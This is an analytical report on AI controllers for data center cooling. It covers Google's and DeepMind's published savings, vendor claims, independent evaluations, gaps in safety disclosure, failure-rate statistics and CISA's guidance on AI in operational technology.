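Jim Gao, who worked on both of Google's systems, later co-founded Phaidra and is now its chief executive. Phaidra sells AI control for data center cooling, and one of its customers is STT GDC, a data center operator based in Singapore. Intelligent CIO APAC reported that the savings in STT GDC's pilot "are expected to increase from a 10 % baseline to as high as 30 %" as the software receives more data. The 30 percent is a forecast, and the expected increase resembles the rise from 12 to 30 percent that Google reported in 2018. A year of metered results from STT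 GDC would help show whether a similar improvement happens outside Google.

Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* advertises 30 percent lower cooling costs, 25 percent better energy efficiency and about 80 percent less thermal overshoot (temperatures rising past their target). It describes these figures as measured in production but gives no site, baseline or period. A customer endorsement on the same page, from the chief technology officer of Aligned Data Centers, is about an AI assistant for operators and doesn't mention energy savings.

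Phaidra's approach to safety is similar to Google's narrow operating range. The company describes deliberately "overconstraining" a new controller for the first few months by keeping its setpoint limits well inside those promised to the data center's tenant.

In March 2026, Phaidra announced a method of controlling liquid cooling for AI servers, developed with NVIDIA and the data center companies CoreWeave and Applied Digital. These servers slow down soon after losing coolant flow, so the controller's response to a fault matters more than in an air-cooled room.

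Siemens advertises an average cooling energy saving of 40 percent across more than 500 installations, and a 5 to 10 percent improvement in PUE. If server energy stayed the same, cooling must have been about 12.5 to 25 percent of those sites' total energy use. The figures are consistent with each other, but these sites could save a larger share of their energy than Google's, where cooling was probably closer to 4 percent of the total. Siemens does not say how the sites controlled cooling before.

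A reported "pilot" can also provide very little live evidence. In *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*, Chauhan attributes savings of 15 to 25 percent to a simulation and a pilot deployment together, but all the energy figures come from the simulation. The live test involved one air handler for a "short duration". NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, but that announcement contains no results.

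### What independent evaluators measured

US government-funded evaluations are older and mostly concern simpler technology. *Demonstration of Intelligent Control and Fan Improvements in Computer Room Air Handlers* (Coles, Greenberg and Vita, 2012) tested software from the company Vigilent at a Digital Realty data center near Los Angeles. Coles and Greenberg worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Vita at Vigilent. The software used closed-loop control without machine learning. It read temperatures near the servers over a wireless network and slowed the fans until the warmest reading in each room was at or just below its target.

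Fan power fell from 233 to 147 kilowatts, or 37 percent. The baseline was easy to beat, because every fan in use had been running at full speed. Fan power varies with the cube of fan speed, so slowing them all by 14 percent would save as much. The savings also varied between rooms, from about 4 percent to 75 percent or more, which a single percentage for the whole data center can obscure. Two rooms already needed their fans at nearly full speed to keep the servers cool, so the software could hardly slow them.

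The comparison covered two hours in the morning without the software and two hours in the afternoon with it. The short gap limited changes in server load and weather, but four hours of data can't show how the software would perform in another season. Coles and colleagues checked Vigilent's power readings with portable instruments and found the software had understated the savings. None of the accounts of learned controllers describes a similar check.

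Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's earlier *Demonstration of Datacenter Automation Software and Hardware (DASH)* estimated that the control system at California's Franchise Tax Board would save $30,564 a year and pay for itself in 1.9 years. A later project installed Vigilent's software in eight State of California data centers, where it used each site's historical data to adjust temperature and airflow. This software is closer to a learned controller, but Vigilent itself wrote the project's final report, *Recovery Act*.

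GSA, the agency that manages US federal buildings, published results from a test of a wireless sensor network at a data center in St. Louis, where cooling load fell by 48 percent. The test did not involve a learned controller. Staff may have been able to make most of the improvements just by knowing better where the heat was.

### Do savings as large as Google's recur?

Vendors advertise savings as large as Google's, but the measured savings from learned controllers elsewhere are smaller, at around 14 to 21 percent, and apply only to the fans in one part of the cooling system. The larger measured reductions, 37 and 48 percent, did not involve machine learning. A large percentage is therefore weak evidence of a sophisticated controller, because simpler changes can also save a lot of energy when the original system is wasteful.

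These trials don't contradict Google's figures either. Neither GDS nor Meta let its controller run chillers and cooling towers, which were central to Google's system, so their percentages refer to different equipment. Ullah and colleagues cite a review of machine learning in data centers where reported energy reductions range from 2 to 89 percent, so wide a range that almost any result would look typical.

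The trials strengthen the case that learned controllers can run live cooling equipment for long periods and save some energy. GDS and Meta used different methods in different kinds of buildings, and both improved on conventional control. No one has independently evaluated either trial.

### Failures, fallbacks and extreme heat

Outside Google and DeepMind, operators have published almost nothing about failures of learned controllers in live data centers. The clearest example of a reported failure is the overheating on the small test installation in China. Meta and Zhan et al. report no temperature violations in their live trials, but they don't report how often staff intervened or whether the controllers ever had to be switched off. Chauhan describes a fallback to a safe mode or a standard control sequence if temperatures approach an alarm threshold, but reports no test of it.

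Zhan and colleagues did observe one sudden change in load, when a server rack's power use dropped sharply and then rose again. They compared two of the room's air handlers, one under each kind of control. The PID controller kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve, while the learned controller adjusted both. This is good evidence that the learned controller responded to the servers, but the event involved a single rack and no equipment failure.

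The lack of evidence about extreme heat is a more important gap, particularly at Meta, where the servers depend directly on outside air for cooling. Meta broke down its airflow savings by supply air temperature and says that simulated scenarios make the controller more reliable in unusual events. It has not published a comparison from a heat wave, when the old and new setpoints might be close together and a mistake would leave little spare cooling. The trial in China included part of a summer, but the learned controller did not run the chilled-water plant, which had to compensate for the hot weather.

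## What did Google disclose about safety testing, and what did it leave out?

Validating the autonomous controller means checking whether it saves energy, whether it keeps the plant within its limits, and whether the limits and fallbacks protect the servers when something breaks. Google's announcements give results only for energy. Gamble and Gao report savings of around 30 percent and graph them over about ten months. On safety, they write that the system is "operating safely and dependably" and outline its design. Their post's other numbers, such as eight safety mechanisms and thousands of sensors, describe the system's design rather than its performance.

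Success on one question doesn't imply success on the others. For example, a controller could save energy by letting the water run slightly too warm every afternoon. A controller that never broke a limit would never trigger the automatic failover for violations, so that failover would remain untested until a real fault occurred or engineers caused one on purpose.

For its results on limits to be useful, Google would need to report how often the plant went outside each limit, by how much and for how long, alongside the same figures for the conventional rules. It would also need to list the faults its engineers induced to test the fallbacks, and what happened each time. For example, an entry might record that they cut the cloud link at full load, the local control system took over after 90 seconds, and the water warmed by 0.4°C in the meantime.

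### What is public

In this table, "undisclosed" means missing from Google's two announcements, its papers and patents on related systems, and interviews with people who worked on the project. Google may have published some of this information elsewhere.

| Item | Status | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy savings | Headline disclosed | Around 30 percent, with a graph | The measurements behind the graph |
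| Safety mechanisms | Disclosed in outline | A list of eight | Thresholds and response times |
| Number and location of sites | Partly disclosed | "Multiple" data centers, at least one in the Midwest | The number, the names and the start dates |
| Hours under AI control | Partly disclosed | The period covered by the graph | Hours at each site |
| Limit violations | Undisclosed | A general statement that the system is safe | How many, how large and how long |
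| Automatic and manual exits | Undisclosed | Both are possible | How many, and the reasons |
| Deliberately induced faults | Undisclosed | Nothing about the controller | Which faults, and the results |
| Extreme weather | Partly disclosed | Anecdotes about winter and a tornado watch | Temperatures and spare cooling in a heat wave |
| Checks on retrained models | Undisclosed | A claim that performance improves with data | Tests, approvals and ways to undo a bad update |
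| Outside review | Undisclosed | Peer reviews of a different Google controller | Any independent assessment of this one |

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, by then running Phaidra, said that the 2016 pilot took place at "a couple of data centers", whereas Evans and Gao had mentioned only one. He also said that the software kept to the same temperatures, minimum pump speeds and limits on switching chillers as the operators had used before. This is the most specific public statement about limits in Google's own data centers. But Gao was recalling the recommendation system, and he did not explain how anyone had checked that the plant stayed within those limits.

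The interview also suggests that vetting was looser than the announcements imply. At a site in Iowa, Gao and the plant operators thought the software had learned the wrong thing, but they tried its suggestions anyway, and energy use fell sharply. That was a reasonable experiment if the limits held and the operators could reverse the change. By Gao's account, operators also grew tired of checking their email for new instructions about every 15 minutes. At that rate they would check about 96 times a day, and few people could examine that many proposals carefully.

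According to Gao, Mustafa Suleyman and Joe Kava decided to go to full automation. Gao did not mention any test that the software had to pass first.

At a 90-megawatt data center, Gao's colleague submitted a code change from a laptop, and after it went into the software, a bus-sized chiller started up next to them. This was the first sign that commands from the cloud could control the equipment. A safety test would also have sent commands that the plant was supposed to refuse. Gao didn't say whether the team had sent any, who had approved the code, or whether the building was already running live services.

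### The publication promised in 2016

Evans and Gao wrote that they would explain their method in an "upcoming publication" so that other operators could benefit. No paper appears to have done this for the 2016 system, though several later documents cover parts of the method.

DeepMind's patent application comes closest on the method, but it covers many variants and contains no results from a data center.

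Lazic and colleagues published their paper on fans and valves two years after the promise, but it covered different equipment and a different kind of model. When they mentioned DeepMind's work on PUE, they cited only Gao's 2014 white paper, which predates DeepMind's involvement.

The best candidate for a fuller account is the 2022 BCOOLER paper. Luo and colleagues describe the algorithm, the network sizes, the rules for leaving AI control and many of the problems they encountered. Another operator could learn more from this than from most short papers on a successful test. But for Google's data centers, they cite only the 2018 blog post. Many of them worked at DeepMind or Google and would probably have known about a fuller account, so there was probably none to cite by then.

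A paper about a university and a commercial complex therefore partly fulfilled the promise six years later. A paper on the original test could have compared predicted and measured temperatures and reported how often the constraint models were wrong. Those figures would have been useful evidence about safety, even for a system that only made recommendations.

### How much would a clean record prove?

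Suppose Google had announced that the controller had never failed, where a failure means that the controller and its safeguards together let the servers overheat. If failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per site-year, the chance of seeing none in T site-years is

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. With no failures in T site-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/T.

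Google has not disclosed how many sites were involved. If there were five sites running for nine months, the total would be 3.75 site-years, and the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 3.75, or 0.8 failures per site-year. A record of no failures would then be compatible with a true rate of four failures a year across the five sites. If the true rate were one failure per site every five years, there would still be a 47 percent chance of seeing none in the nine months.

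Showing that the rate is below one failure per hundred site-years would take about 300 site-years without a failure, or 60 years at five sites. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 site-years. That target is not especially strict for Google, because a company with 35 campuses would still have a failure about every three years at that rate.

Google may have much better evidence by now. If the controller had run for nine years at all 13 of the campuses listed in 2016, with no failures, the record would cover 117 site-years and put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one per 39 site-years. But there is no public information on how many of those campuses used it, or for how long.

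Even these bounds are optimistic, because failures at different sites are not fully independent. If every site runs the same software, a bad update could affect them all at once. Some hours also test the controller more than others. Suppose each site has 20 hours a year hot enough to use up nearly all its spare cooling capacity. Five sites would have about 75 such hours in nine months if the heat were spread evenly over the year, and far fewer if the period missed most of the summer. Thousands of mild nights would add to T without testing the controller when spare capacity is low.

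Deliberate tests provide evidence about the fallback much faster. By the same arithmetic, if the fallback works in all 300 tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of failing is about 1 percent per attempt. Five sites that each tested it once a week could collect those results in 60 weeks. If a site needs its fallback twice a year, a 1 percent chance of failure each time would mean one failure every 50 years on average. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, though, such as a heat wave with a pump out of service.

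### Retraining weakens even this evidence

The calculation is also valid only if the same system ran the whole time. BCOOLER used newly trained networks every day. If Google did the same in its data centers, nine months of operation would involve about 270 versions. At five sites, each version would have a record of only five site-days, and its upper bound would be more than 200 failures per site-year, which is too high to be useful.

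The record is better treated as evidence about the process that produces the networks. If the training method, the checks and the limits stay the same, and 270 successive versions cause no trouble, that is some reason to trust the next one. But these things tend to change. Luo and colleagues mention that the software that turned BCOOLER's choices into equipment commands changed several times during one experiment. Google's plan to widen the controller's operating range would be another such change.

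Retraining can also work well for months and then go wrong when bad data comes in. If a temperature sensor sticks and the networks retrain on its readings overnight, the next day's version may be worse than any before it. A good release procedure would test every new version on a fixed set of recorded situations, including heat waves and broken sensors, then try it at one site before the others and keep the old version ready.

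Luo and colleagues' engineering score was a test of this kind, but it didn't cover behavior after a fault. It is unclear whether each daily version had to pass the test or only new designs.

The local limits and the site's conventional rules don't change when the model is retrained, so evidence about them can build up over the years, as long as engineers repeat the tests after altering the plant or the control software.

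### What Google's incident reports contain

Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) gives a detailed timeline of the shutdown of a Google data center in London on 19 July 2022. Google's engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 2:33 p.m. London time and began assessing possible fixes half an hour later. At 6:05 p.m. they shut down the servers to avoid damage and a longer outage. The cooling was working again at 10:13 p.m.

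The report does not mention a learned cooling controller or any other automated cooling control. The "followup AIs" it refers to are action items, and the automation it discusses is for moving cloud services to other locations. Google attributed the overheating to failed cooling systems and extreme heat, but the trade publication Computing pointed out that Google had not said why the systems failed.

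This omission doesn't show whether a learned controller was involved. The building may never have had one, or its controller may have been switched off, unrelated to the failure, or partly responsible for it. Google could settle the question by disclosing whether the building had the controller, whether it was running the cooling at 2:33 p.m., and when it stopped. At the time of the report, Google Cloud was still analyzing the cooling failure and planned to audit cooling equipment and standards across the data centers that house its cloud services.

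Google did not explain the cooling failure in its report on the London outage, but it did disclose other mistakes. Its staff had accidentally directed internal traffic away from all three zones in the region instead of only the affected one, which made the outage worse.

Google Cloud (2026) gave more detail about the July 2026 overheating in the Netherlands and identified the chiller controller that had dropped offline. The facility's staff gave the chiller controllers a portable backup power supply, and Google listed an investigation of the backup arrangements for pump control as due in September. This account doesn't mention a learned controller either.

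Incident reports are also a poor way to count a controller's failures, because Google writes them about disruptions to cloud customers. If the controller let the water get too warm and the conventional rules cooled it within ten minutes, no customer would notice and the event wouldn't appear on the cloud status page, even though engineers would learn a lot from it.

### How the design compares with official guidance

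Since 2018, governments have begun to publish advice on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States and abroad, counts building management systems as operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and came seven years after Google's announcement, so it is a useful comparison but not a standard that Google failed to meet.

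Google's 2018 design included several safeguards that CISA later recommended. CISA advises operators to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to conventional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for when this happens, and to set safe operating bounds for the equipment. Google had a fallback, automatic failover and two sets of limits. Its thresholds are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether they were strict enough.

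Google's design fits less well with CISA's advice to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Under Google's autonomous controller, people no longer approved each setting. The advice does not rule out such control, and Google did restrict its controller to a narrow operating range. But CISA's examples of AI use at the supervisory level are finding faults, predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations, all of which leave the decision to people.

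CISA also prefers that a plant push its data out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access to the plant's network. A cloud-based controller's commands still have to reach the plant. The local control system could fetch them, which would expose the plant less than an open inbound connection, but Google has not disclosed how the link works. An attacker who took over the cloud software might be able to send harmful commands, and the local limits would then protect the plant against sabotage as well as bad predictions.

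The guidance recommends testing the AI first on equipment set up for the purpose, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. Virtual controllers can help in the early stages. The public accounts of Google's work begin with working plants, describing a test at a live data center in 2016 and the chiller that started up next to Gao. Google may have done earlier tests elsewhere, but the announcements don't describe any. A test bench would have been particularly useful for the local control system, because engineers could have sent it thousands of forbidden commands without endangering any servers.

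CISA also recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, with an identity that distinguishes its actions from those of people and other machines. Google must have recorded most of this to train its networks. After an incident, investigators would also need to know which version of the networks was running and whether the local control system had changed the command. CISA also advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. For cooling, that could mean comparing the controller with carefully improved rules, but Gamble and Gao compared it only with the plant's historical performance.

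The guidance does not make it easy to certify a system like Google's. CISA notes that current international standards for AI are mostly aimed at office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. The guidance also mainly covers what operators should do rather than what they should publish, so Google could follow all of it without releasing any test results.

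### Reasons for Google's silence

Google had good reasons to publish less than a researcher would want. It had no duty to publish safety results for its own cooling plants. It also had a strong incentive to be careful, because it owned the buildings and servers, and an overheated data center would cost far more than the controller could save. The conventional rules remained available as a backup, so Google was not asking the public to trust an untested replacement for all the plant's other controls.

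Security is another good reason to withhold details. CISA lists logic diagrams, operating sequences and safety information among the data most valuable to attackers. Temperature and flow readings can also reveal what a facility is doing. Someone who knew the controller's limits, response times and sensor locations would have a better idea of how to cause damage without setting off an alarm.

Google also had commercial reasons for withholding details. Competitors would like to know how much computing goes on in a data center, and they could estimate it from the amount of heat the cooling plant removes. The method was also potentially valuable, since Suleyman had talked about offering it to other operators, and DeepMind and Google were applying for patents.

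These reasons justify keeping details secret, but they are less convincing for totals. Google already publishes the PUE of individual campuses. It could have reported the site-years under AI control, the number of limit violations, the number of exits and the results of deliberate fault tests, all without naming a site or revealing a setpoint. Readers might misunderstand the totals, since fifty automatic exits a year could mean either that the controller was unreliable or that Google had set cautious thresholds and the failover was working well. A short explanation of the causes would have helped readers interpret them.

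Google's cloud customers shared the risk. They lost service during the London outage, and they would also lose service if a controller caused an outage.

The argument for publishing is stronger because Google presented the system as an example for others. Gamble and Gao wrote that the technology could be useful in other industrial settings. Those settings may have worse data and weaker backups. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gao called Google "an anomaly" in the amount and quality of its data, and said that some of Phaidra's customers did not store their sensor readings for more than a few months. Such an operator would need to know how often Google's controller had relied on its safeguards before deciding whether a plant with fewer safeguards could use a similar system.
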